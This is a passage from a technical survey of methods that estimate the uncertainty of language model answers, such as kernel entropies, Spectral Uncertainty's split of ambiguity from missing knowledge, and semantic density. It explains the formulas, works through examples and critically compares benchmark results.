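In tests on 16 models and four European languages, the method ranked second by AUROC to CCP, an earlier claim-level method that relies on an NLI model. It did better than CCP where avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every false claim. Over the range in which a detector flags up to 20% of the false claims, its average precision (the share of flagged claims that are false) was 0.78, against 0.69 for CCP. It added 5.6% to text generation time and ran on a CPU, while CCP at comparable accuracy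 added 46% on a GPU.

The method of combining the graph with the token probabilities clearly affected performance. With four Wikipedia neighbors per token, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.404 for the graph alone, 0.452 for the token probabilities alone and 0.476 for the scaled kernel. An equal-weight sum of the kernels, the form that $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ takes, reached only 0.412, and no weighted sum tested did better than the token probabilities alone.

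## Kernels on embeddings, and separating ambiguous questions from missing knowledge

Kernel language entropy builds its kernel from NLI labels and a graph. A sentence encoder makes both unnecessary, because the similarity of two answers can come directly from the distance between their embeddings. A common formula for this is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2\right)$$

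where $x$ and $y$ are the embeddings and $\gamma$ sets the bandwidth. Identical embeddings have similarity 1, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the similarity fall faster with distance. A matrix of RBF similarities never has a negative eigenvalue, whatever the vectors are, so its von Neumann entropy always exists.

The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\cos\theta$ is their cosine similarity. Hoche and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between correct answers and altered copies, which becomes a kernel similarity of 0.84 at $\gamma=1$. The kernel only rescales the encoder's distances, so it cannot correct them.

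### Predictive kernel entropy

A kernel acts as an inner product between feature vectors, $k(x,y)=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(y)\rangle$. For the RBF kernel these vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but the calculations need only their inner products, which the kernel supplies. The mean embedding $\mu$ is the average of the feature vectors of a model's answers. Its length is 1 when all the answers are identical, and it gets shorter as they spread out.

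Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, define predictive kernel entropy as minus the squared length of the mean embedding. With $n$ sampled answers,

$$-\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = -\Big\langle \frac1n\sum_i\varphi(x_i),\ \frac1n\sum_j\varphi(x_j)\Big\rangle = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)$$

which is minus the average pairwise similarity. In the bridge example it is −0.9 in the near case and −0.5 in the far case, and the higher number means more spread. Adding 1 gives 0.1 and 0.5, the average dissimilarity of Lin and colleagues, so the two scores rank questions identically if they use the same similarity matrix.

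These figures include each answer's similarity with itself, which is always 1. Gruber and Buettner use an estimator that leaves out these self-pairs and divides by $n(n-1)$, which gives −0.87 and −0.33. This removes a bias that would make the answers in small samples look too similar, but does not change the ranking of questions with the same number of answers.

The quantity comes from the theory of kernel scores, which are loss functions for predicted distributions. If a model's answers follow the distribution $P$ and the true answer is $y$, the loss is

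$$S_k(P,y)=\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2-2\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\left[k(Y,y)\right]$$

A model that always gives the right answer has a loss of −1, and one that always gives the same answer, completely dissimilar to the right one, has a loss of 1. If the true answers also follow $P$, so that the model's spread matches the real variation in the answers, the expected loss is $\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2-2\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2=-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2$, which is the predictive kernel entropy.

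Language models need not meet that condition. A model that repeats a misconception has the lowest possible entropy and may have the highest loss. In Gruber and Buettner's tests on other media, the correlation between entropy and loss was about 0.95 for generated images. For synthetic speech it was strong but negative, because the badly fitted outputs varied less.

For language, they tested OPT models of several sizes on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. They sampled 10 answers per question on TriviaQA and 20 on CoQA, and counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a threshold. Predictive kernel entropy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, token-probability entropy, P(True) and average word overlap in almost all cases. RBF, cosine and polynomial kernels gave similar results. The comparison with semantic entropy doesn't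 isolate the effect of graded similarity, though, because semantic entropy used an NLI model and token probabilities while kernel entropy used an encoder.

### The entropy of a distribution

The von Neumann entropy of a similarity matrix describes one sample of answers. Bach (2022), in *Information Theory with Kernel Methods*, extends it to the distribution that the sample comes from. He starts from the covariance operator,

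$$\Sigma_P=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\varphi(X)\varphi(X)^*\right]$$

where $\varphi(X)\varphi(X)^*$ is the projection onto the direction of one answer's feature vector. If every answer has similarity 1 with itself, the eigenvalues of this average are never negative and sum to one. The kernel von Neumann entropy of the distribution is then

$$H(P)=-\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P\ln\Sigma_P\right)$$

When different answers have similarity zero, the eigenvalues are the answers' probabilities, and $H(P)$ is the Shannon entropy. Bach's general definition adds correction terms that cancel when the outcomes are symmetric. Research on language models uses the plain form above.

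The operator can be infinite-dimensional, so computing its eigenvalues directly looks hopeless. With $n$ samples, however, the estimate $\hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^*$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the ordinary matrix $K/n$, where $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$. Bach's argument takes three steps:

- The output of $\hat\Sigma$ is always a combination of the samples' feature vectors. An eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue must therefore have the form $f=\sum_j\alpha_j\varphi(x_j)$, and applying the operator gives $\hat\Sigma f=\frac1n\sum_i(K\alpha)_i\varphi(x_i)$.
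- If $K\alpha=n\lambda\alpha$ with $\lambda\neq0$, the right-hand side is $\lambda f$, so each nonzero eigenvalue of $K/n$ is an eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$.
- Conversely, if $\hat\Sigma f=\lambda f$, taking inner products with every $\varphi(x_j)$ gives $K(K\alpha)=n\lambda(K\alpha)$, so $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $K/n$. ∎

Zero eigenvalues add nothing to the entropy, so the entropy of the $n\times n$ matrix equals that of $\hat\Sigma$. For samples with unequal weights, Bach multiplies the kernel matrix on both sides by the square roots of the weights, and Dentan and colleagues use the same form for token probabilities.

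The entropy is also concave, meaning that a mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of the distributions in it. The estimate from a finite sample is therefore too low on average. Both facts matter when the entropy is split into parts.

### Same average similarity, different entropy

Predictive kernel entropy and von Neumann entropy can be computed from the same matrix, but predictive kernel entropy depends only on the length of the mean embedding, while von Neumann entropy depends on every eigenvalue of the matrix. Two sets of four answers show the difference. One is the far case of the bridge example, with two pairs of identical answers and no similarity between the pairs. In the other, all four answers differ, and any two have similarity 1/3.

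| Four answers | Average similarity | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Von Neumann entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated pairs | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 2 |
| Every pair with similarity 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 1.242 | 3.46 |

In both sets, the pattern that all the answers share has an eigenvalue of 0.5, equal to the average similarity. The remaining 0.5 lies in one direction in the first set and is spread over three in the second. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) accordingly describes the entropy as a measure of effective dimensionality.

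It is unclear which set should worry a user more. At least half the answers in the first set must be wrong, but the second could be four loosely related guesses or four partly overlapping descriptions of the truth.

### Splitting the entropy by interpretation

Suppose the town in the bridge example has two bridges, a road bridge from 1931 and a railway bridge from 1874. A model that knows both dates may still alternate between them, because the question doesn't specify which bridge. Uncertainty from the question itself is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from the model's missing knowledge, epistemic. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that a detector that ignores this distinction predicts errors on ambiguous questions merely because the answers vary. The remedies also differ, since ambiguity requires asking the user a follow-up question,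 while missing knowledge requires a search or a better model.

The usual way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in machine learning is to train several models. Disagreement between the models counts as epistemic, and the average uncertainty within each counts as aleatoric. Training several large language models is too expensive, so Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead. A language model writes several clarified versions of it, and the target model answers each. Disagreement between the answers to different clarifications counts as aleatoric, and the uncertainty that remains within each clarification counts as epistemic, which is the reverse of the usual assignment. They sort the answers into hard groups and measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy.

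Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep this design but replace the groups with a kernel on embeddings. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, has five steps:

1. Ask a language model for up to ten clarifications of the question.
2. Sample ten answers from the target model for each clarification.
3. Embed all the answers and compute their RBF similarities.
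4. Compute the von Neumann entropy of the answers to each clarification, and average these entropies.
5. Compute the entropy of all the answers pooled together, and subtract the average.

If $P_w$ is the distribution of answers to clarification $w$, and $P$ is the pooled distribution, the split is

$$H(P)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[H(P_w)\right]}_{\text{within clarifications}}+\underbrace{H(P)-\mathbb{E}_w\left[H(P_w)\right]}_{\text{between clarifications}}$$

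The equation holds by construction, and by concavity, the second term is never negative. With von Neumann entropy, this term is the Holevo information, a quantity from quantum information theory.

Walha and colleagues read the term within clarifications as missing knowledge. Once a clarification has fixed the meaning, a model that knows the answer should give the same one every time, so any remaining spread suggests that it doesn't know. They read the Holevo term as ambiguity, because different clarifications of an ambiguous question lead to different answers. The clarifications of a clear question barely differ, so the answers should have the same distribution under each. One of their examples asks who has won the most World Series championships in baseball, where "who" could mean a team or a player.

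### Where the reading fails

The bridge example can test this interpretation. In the table below, each question has two versions, the model answers each version twice, and the dates 1931 and 1874 have similarity 0. For the ambiguous question, one version names the road bridge and the other names the railway bridge. For the clear question, the two versions are different wordings of the same request.

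| Question and model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, model knows both dates | 1931, 1931 | 1874, 1874 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Clear, model is unsure | 1931, 1874 | 1931, 1874 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, model knows one date and gives it for both | 1931, 1931 | 1931, 1931 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, model's guess depends on the wording | 1931, 1931 | 1874, 1874 | 0 | 0.693 |

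The first two rows have the intended scores. In the third, the question is ambiguous and the model lacks knowledge, yet both terms are zero. The fourth row has the same scores as the first, although the problem is missing knowledge rather than an ambiguous question.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, describe both failures, which they call suppression and inflation, and prove when they occur. They argue that detecting ambiguity doesn't require answers, because answers add nothing to the clarifications when the model gives each interpretation a different, consistent answer, and can mislead when it doesn't. They instead group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, without generating answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, this method detected ambiguous inputs with an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for answer-based methods,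 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Its scores were also much less correlated with epistemic uncertainty. The gain in AUROC is small, but the result suggests that much of the useful signal is in the clarifications.

When two interpretations of a question share an answer, a low score is arguably right for a system that only has to decide whether to answer now. Nahum and colleagues mention the tallest building in the world, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They still count the question as ambiguous because the difference could matter later in the conversation.

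Small samples also cause some missing knowledge to be counted as ambiguity. Suppose a model guesses evenly among ten unrelated answers to a clear question, and the clarifier produces ten rewordings. The true Holevo term is zero. But a sample of ten answers to each rewording rarely includes all ten possible answers, so the average entropy per rewording is about 1.77 instead of 2.30. The pooled sample of 100 has an entropy of about 2.26, so the estimated Holevo term is 0.49 on average. That is not far below the 0.693 for the model that knows both bridges.

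Hou and colleagues say that the term within clarifications estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that this departs from the traditional definition. A clarified question such as "Name a bridge that opened in 1931" has many right answers, so even a knowledgeable model can vary its answer. More generally, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on context. If an earlier message had named the road bridge, the same question would not be ambiguous.

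Graded similarity has its own drawback here, because the Holevo term depends on the distance between the answers rather than between the interpretations. If the encoder gives 1931 and 1874 a cosine similarity of 0.91, the first row's score at $\gamma=1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.28.

### The ambiguity experiments

Walha and colleagues tested the Holevo term on two datasets. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that annotators marked as ambiguous or not. The other dataset, AmbigInst, which Hou and colleagues generated with ChatGPT, has easy tasks with ambiguous or clear instructions. GPT-4o wrote the clarifications, and the target models were Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 4 Maverick. AUROC here is the probability that an ambiguous input gets a higher score than a clear one.

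| Score | AmbigQA: Phi-4 | Llama 4 | AmbigInst: Phi-4 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Predictive kernel entropy | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Hou and colleagues, between clarifications | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Spectral Uncertainty, between clarifications | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

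On AmbigQA, the three scores that don't use clarifications are close to chance. They measure total spread, which hard but unambiguous questions also produce. The split clearly helps with Phi-4, but an AUROC of 0.60 with Llama 4 would not be much use for deciding when to ask a user for clarification.

The last two rows of the table come closest to testing grading, because both methods use clarifications and ten answers to each. Walha and colleagues also tested three Qwen-3 models. On AmbigQA, the graded method's AUROC was higher than that of hard groups by 0.01 and 0.04 with the two smaller models, and lower by less than 0.01 with the largest. The average gain on AmbigQA over all five models is 0.02. A single AUROC on 200 questions has a sampling error of about 0.04, although comparing methods on the same questions reduces the error in the difference.

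The average gain on AmbigInst is much larger, about 0.10, but grading may not be the cause. Nearly half of its tasks involve sorting a list, and "Apple, Book, Pen" and "Pen, Book, Apple" have similar embeddings despite being different answers. Walha and colleagues therefore raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 100 for this dataset alone. This lowers the similarity of two answers at a distance of 0.4 from 0.85 to about one ten-millionth. Only nearly identical embeddings then count as alike, which is close to a hard partition. The advantage over Hou and colleagues' method may therefore come from distinguishing answers better.

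Better clarifications might help more than a better entropy measure. In Hou and colleagues' original experiments, with GPT-3.5 as the target model, replacing the generated clarifications with the datasets' own raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90 on AmbigQA and from 0.81 to 0.97 on AmbigInst. The higher figures are upper bounds, since the datasets' clarifications come from the same annotations as the labels. In Spectral Uncertainty, the clarifier also affects the score directly. If it replies that no clarification is needed, there is only one version of the question, and the Holevo term is exactly zero whatever the target model answers.

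### More answers, and the test on correctness

Spectral Uncertainty can use up to 100 answers per question, while semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and predictive kernel entropy had 10 each. This could have been a large advantage, because Gruber and Buettner found that the AUROC of predictive kernel entropy rose steadily with the number of answers. To check, Walha and colleagues gave the three simpler scores 57 answers per question, the average that Spectral Uncertainty used on AmbigQA. With Phi-4, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy improved by less than 0.02. Predictive kernel entropy rose from 0.48 to 0.56, still far below Spectral Uncertainty's 0.69, so extra answers alone do not explain the result on ambiguity.

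Embeddings saved computing time in the same test. Spectral Uncertainty took 32 seconds per question. With 57 answers, predictive kernel entropy took 12 seconds, while kernel language entropy took 188 seconds because comparing every pair in both directions requires 3,192 NLI passes. Hou and colleagues' method, which groups the answers to every clarification, took 140 seconds.

Walha and colleagues used the total entropy to predict whether an answer was correct. On 300 questions from each dataset, its AUROC was 0.92 with Phi-4 and 0.85 with Llama 4 for TriviaQA, and 0.82 and 0.75 for Natural Questions. These were the best results in three of the four settings, though Hou and colleagues' hard groups came within 0.03 in all of them. For this test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each question instead of clarifications, so the method pooled 50 answers per question and did not use the split into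 ambiguity and missing knowledge. Paraphrasing can also reveal answers that change with the wording, which repeated sampling from one prompt cannot do. The comparison with an equal number of answers covered only ambiguity detection, so it is unclear how much of the method's lead over the 10-answer scores in predicting correctness comes from the kernel rather than from the extra answers and varied prompts.

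## Semantic density: a confidence score for one answer

Kernel language entropy and Spectral Uncertainty give each question one score, which all its answers share. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) scores each answer separately. The score is high when the answer agrees in meaning with the answers to which the model assigns high probability. The formula is based on kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method.

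### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation turns a set of measurements into a smooth curve that is high where values are common. It places a small bump on each measurement and averages the bumps. For measurements $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the height of the curve at $z$ is

$$\hat f(z)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{z-z_i}{h}\right)$$

where the kernel $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ is the bandwidth. One common shape is the Epanechnikov kernel, $K(u)=\tfrac34(1-u^2)$ for $u$ between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere.

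Suppose three trains arrive 1, 1.5 and 4 minutes late, and the bandwidth is one minute. At 1.2 minutes, the first two bumps have heights of 0.72 and 0.68 and the third is zero there, so the estimate is 1.40/3 = 0.47. At 4 minutes the estimate is 0.25, and at 2.8 minutes it is zero. The factor of 3/4 gives each bump an area of 1, so the area under the whole curve is also 1, as a probability density requires.

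Answers are discrete, so a direct adaptation would weight each distinct answer by how often it appears in the sample. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of an answer's probability, and more runs take more compute. A language model's token probabilities give that probability directly, so one copy of each answer is enough, and Qiu and Miikkulainen use all their samples for distinct answers.

### How the score works

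The method has five steps:

1. Choose the target answer $y_*$, the one to score.
2. Draw $M$ distinct reference answers to the same question, usually ten, by diverse beam search.
3. Give each reference $y_i$ the weight $w_i=p(y_i\mid x)^{1/L_i}$, where $L_i$ is its number of tokens.
4. Compute the kernel similarity $K_i$ between the target and each reference.
5. Take the weighted average:

$$\mathrm{SD}(y_*\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_iK_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i}$$

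Diverse beam search builds several answers side by side and penalizes tokens that other answers have already used at the same position. The first answer takes the most probable token each time, and the penalty pushes later answers towards different tokens.

The exponent in step 3 corrects for length, since multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look improbable. It also brings the weights closer together. If two four-token answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their weights are 0.97 and 0.32, so the second answer's share rises from about 1% to about a quarter. The experiments also rescale the token probabilities with a temperature of 0.1, which has the opposite effect because it favors the most probable tokens.

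### What the kernel reduces to

In $D$ dimensions, the Epanechnikov kernel at bandwidth 1 is

$$K(\mathbf v)=\frac{\Gamma(2+D/2)}{\pi^{D/2}}\left(1-\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2\right)\quad\text{for }\lVert\mathbf v\rVert\le1$$

and zero elsewhere, where $\mathbf v$ is the difference between two embeddings and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The constant in front is 0.75 in one dimension, but for embeddings with 768 dimensions it has more than 600 digits. Qiu and Miikkulainen drop it so that scores from encoders of different sizes are comparable, which leaves one minus the squared distance.

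They define the distance in an idealized space where every embedding has length 1/2. Answers with the same meaning are at distance 0, unrelated answers at $\sqrt2/2$, and contradictory answers at 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between two embeddings,

$$\lVert\mathbf v_*-\mathbf v_i\rVert^2=\tfrac14+\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cos\theta=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2},\qquad K_i=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

The kernel is therefore 1 for equivalent answers, 1/2 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones.

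The experiments, however, use an NLI model instead of embeddings. Qiu and Miikkulainen explain that existing encoders measure similarity of meaning poorly and encode a text as a whole, not an answer in the context of its question. As an example of the first problem, Hoche and colleagues found a cosine of 0.91 between correct answers and altered copies. This would give a kernel value of 0.955, but by definition the value should be near zero.

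No encoder could fully meet the definition, which requires contradictory answers to have opposite vectors. The answers "1931", "1874" and "1902" all contradict each other, but if the vectors for "1874" and "1902" are both opposite to the vector for "1931", they are identical, which makes those two answers equivalent under the definition. The lowest cosine that all three pairs of vectors can share is −0.5, which gives a kernel value of 0.25.

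An NLI model avoids this problem because the score needs only a number for each pair, not a set of points. With probabilities $p_e$, $p_n$ and $p_c$ for entailment, neutral and contradiction, the expected squared distance is $p_c+\tfrac12p_n$. The three probabilities sum to one, so

$$K_i=1-p_c-\tfrac12p_n=p_e+\tfrac12p_n$$

In the experiments, the NLI model receives each answer with the question prepended, and the probabilities are averaged over both directions. Kernel language entropy scores the three labels in the same way but normally keeps only the most probable one.

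### A worked case

Semantic density is thus a probability-weighted average of agreement. Suppose the question is "When was the bridge opened?", the target is "1931", and four references have the following weights, rescaled to sum to one.

| Reference | Weight | Relation to "1931" | Kernel | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 0.4 | equivalent | 1 | 0.4 |
| "in 1931" | 0.3 | equivalent | 1 | 0.3 |
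| "in the summer" | 0.2 | neutral | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "1874" | 0.1 | contradictory | 0 | 0 |

The score for "1931" is 0.8. With the same references, "in the summer" scores 0.6 and "1874" scores 0.2.

Half credit for neutral pairs has the same drawback as in kernel language entropy. A low score indicates contradiction more than scatter, since ten equally weighted, unrelated answers score 0.55 each, while answers split evenly between two contradictory dates score 0.5.

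If the kernel were 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, semantic density would be the probability of the target's group, $P(C)$, which is 0.7 for "1931". Semantic entropy is the average of $-\ln P(C)$ over the answers, weighted by their probabilities. Semantic density therefore differs by scoring answers individually and by grading their similarity, and either change could explain an improvement over semantic entropy.

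### Why the result is not a density

Qiu and Miikkulainen acknowledge that without its constant, the kernel no longer has an area of one. The scores also don't add up to one over the possible answers. The four scores in the example already total 2.4, and every new paraphrase of "1931" would add another 0.8.

The score also isn't local, as a density estimate normally is. Two vectors of length 1/2 are never more than 1 apart, so the cut-off in the kernel never excludes anything and every reference counts. This follows from fixing the bandwidth at 1. In the embedding version, the weighted average simplifies to

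$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac{1+\mathbf u_*\cdot\bar{\mathbf u}}{2}$$

where $\mathbf u_*$ is the target's embedding rescaled to length 1 and $\bar{\mathbf u}$ is the weighted mean of the references, rescaled in the same way. Only the target's alignment with the average answer matters. If the references form two equally weighted groups at right angles, their members score 0.75, but an answer halfway between the groups scores 0.85. A density estimate with a narrow bandwidth would be low there.

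This can be an advantage for catching errors. Suppose a model's answers are "1931" and "1934", with weights of 0.4 each, and "the early 1930s", with a weight of 0.2. Each year entails the third answer but not the reverse, so the kernel between each year and that answer is 0.75. The exact years score 0.55 each and the vague answer scores 0.8. The higher score is sensible because the vague answer is true if either year is right. However, the score also favors less specific answers in general.

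Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that users can set a fixed threshold because the score always lies between 0 and 1, but their experiments test only ranking, not calibration.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, do estimate a density. They train a small student model on the embeddings of sampled answers to predict the distribution of meanings from the question alone, before the language model answers. The entropy of the predicted distribution measures uncertainty about the question, and the density at an answer's embedding can serve as a confidence score for that answer. This avoids sampling at the time of use, but the student needs training, whereas semantic density works with any model that exposes its token probabilities.

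### The original evaluation

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven base models (without instruction tuning) from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families, ranging in size from 7 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. They took 990 to 1,800 questions each from CoQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For every question they drew ten references and used each distinct one as a target in turn.

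Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, counting one tie. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the seven models for four of the seven scores compared. "Degree" is Lin and colleagues' score for a single answer, calculated as its average similarity to the sampled answers, with entailment probabilities measuring similarity. "Likelihood" is the answer's length-normalized probability.

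| Score | What it rates | CoQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | answer | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Degree | answer | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood | answer | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | question | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The lead of 0.15 over semantic entropy is weak evidence about the value of graded similarity, because the experiment's design puts question-level scores at a disadvantage. Each question has up to ten target answers, often some right and some wrong, and a question-level score gives them all the same rating. If exactly half the answers to every question were right, any question-level score would have an AUROC of 0.5, however well it measured the spread. Diverse beam search makes mixtures of right and wrong answers more common, because it looks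 for alternatives even when the model puts most of its probability on one answer. It also means that semantic entropy is computed from deliberately varied answers instead of the ordinary random samples that the measure assumes.

The likelihood row shows the disadvantage. Likelihood ignores meaning and uses no other answers, yet it beat semantic entropy in 27 of the 28 combinations.

The comparison with degree is more informative, since both scores rate individual answers and use graded similarity. Semantic density leads by 0.035 on average, ranging from 0.05 on TriviaQA to almost nothing on Natural Questions. The two scores differ in the probability weights and in the half credit for neutral pairs, and the experiments do not separate these effects. Qiu and Miikkulainen attribute the lead to the weights. Semantic density lost two combinations, both to degree, and they found that the model's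 probabilities were badly calibrated in both.

In a paired t-test, the lead over degree had a p-value of about one in ten million. Like the binomial test of Nikitin and colleagues, the t-test treats related combinations as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

### Beam groups, fewer references and summaries

Another experiment partly removes the disadvantage for question-level scores. Qiu and Miikkulainen computed the AUROC separately for each position in the diverse beam search, so each calculation included only one target answer per question. Semantic density did well at every position, from the greedy first answer to the most diverse. The other scores either stayed below it or varied a lot between positions. The reference answers still came from the diverse beam search, so semantic entropy still lacked ordinary random samples.

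They also reduced the number of references from ten to one, and the AUROC fell only slightly as long as at least four remained. Using fewer references saves compute because the language model must generate a full answer for each one. The NLI comparisons add little compute, with at most 20 passes for one target and ten references.

An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer exceeded 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. This is a loose test of correctness. If the true answer is "in May 1931", then "in May 1874" scores 0.67 and passes. Qiu and Miikkulainen repeated the comparison with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and semantic density remained the best measure overall. Its AUROC generally rose as the test became stricter, while that of most other measures fell, so the loose threshold does not explain its lead.

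When seven models summarized 500 news documents in one sentence each, semantic density ranked first for six of them, but the AUROCs were much lower, from 0.55 to 0.68. Semantic density averaged 0.62, against 0.61 for degree and 0.56 for semantic entropy, so its advantage over degree nearly disappeared. For longer texts, Qiu and Miikkulainen propose splitting the response into claims and scoring each one, but they did not test this.

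### Working without token probabilities

The probability weights make semantic density a white-box method. The Python package that *UQLM* (2025) describes includes it among the scores that work only with interfaces that expose token probabilities. For other models, Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest the direct adaptation of kernel density estimation, which replaces each weight with the share of samples that contain the answer:

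$$\hat p(y_*\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{n_i}{N}\,K_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times answer $i$ appears among $N$ random samples. The score is the target's average agreement with the samples, so it is the same as degree except that neutral pairs get half credit. This version needs more samples because it estimates each answer's probability from how often the answer repeats.

If answers are sampled at random and repeats stay in the sum, weighting each answer by its probability counts that probability twice, because likely answers already appear more often. For example, if two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first would appear about eight times in ten samples and the second about twice. Probability weights would then give the first answer 94% of the total weight instead of 80%. Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore remove duplicates before computing the weighted score.

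Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Black-Box LLMs via Star Graphs Connectivity*, replace the token probabilities in another way. They build a star-shaped graph with the target at the center, joined by weighted edges to the other meanings in the sample, and use the graph's connectivity as the confidence score. Their three versions measure connectivity by the graph's density, the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, and the largest eigenvalue of its Laplacian. They report better performance than semantic density with a similar amount of computation.

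### Later tests

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores with one target per question, which removes the main disadvantage for question-level scores. They drew ten ordinary random samples per question from each of three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B). People had labeled the errors in the document task, and a larger Llama model judged the answers in the other tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models. "Degree" here is the question-level form, the average dissimilarity of the whole sample.

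| Task | Semantic density | Degree | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Long factual answers | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Staying faithful to supplied documents | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Declining questions about things that do not exist | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

On short answers, semantic density's lead over semantic entropy is about half as large as in the original evaluation, and its lead over degree is gone. The models, questions and labels also changed, so the number of targets per question may not explain the whole difference. Still, degree is a question-level score that uses no token probabilities, so the tie with it suggests that semantic density is most useful when a system has to choose between several answers to one question.

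In the last two tasks, semantic density did worse than chance. The models declined only 4% to 17% of the questions about nonexistent things, so a refusal may often have differed from the other samples and received a low density even though it was right. For faithfulness to documents, response length alone scored 0.69, well above all three scores in the table.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also found that simpler scores did better than semantic density in a benchmark of 21 methods. Degree and the continuous count of groups, both from Lin and colleagues, had the best overall results on trivia, arithmetic and programming with newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek families.

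Probability weights can also improve degree itself. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models through Semantic Graph Density*, rate the whole question by its average pairwise similarity, but give more weight to pairs of probable answers. In the form that *SeSE* (2025) uses as a baseline, the weight of a pair is

$$\mu(i,j)=\theta\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}+(1-\theta)\,\frac{p_ip_j}{\sum_{k<l}p_kp_l}$$

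where $p_i$ is the length-normalized probability of answer $i$. At $\theta=1$ all pairs count equally and the ranking is that of degree, while at $\theta=0$ only the probabilities matter. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the method beat the best of the other scores by 1.52% in AUROC on CoQA and by 1.22% in AUARC on TriviaQA.

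## Nearest-neighbor entropy and its soft version for answers

Semantic density uses ideas from kernel density estimation, which fixes a bandwidth and measures how much of the sample lies within it. Nearest-neighbor methods instead fix the number of neighbors and measure the distance to them. Statisticians have long used these distances to estimate the entropy of continuous data, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea to sampled answers.

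### Entropy from distances between points

A continuous variable with density $p$ has differential entropy $H=-\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx$. If the density is unknown, we can estimate it from the distances between sampled points, because neighbors are closer together where the density is higher.

Take $n$ points in $D$ dimensions, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, not counting the point itself. A ball of that radius has the volume $c_D\varepsilon_i^D$, where $c_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. It holds about $k$ of the $n$ points, so the density near point $i$ is roughly $k/(n\,c_D\,\varepsilon_i^D)$. Averaging minus the logarithm of this over all the points gives an estimate of the entropy. Kozachenko and Leonenko published the standard version in 1987:

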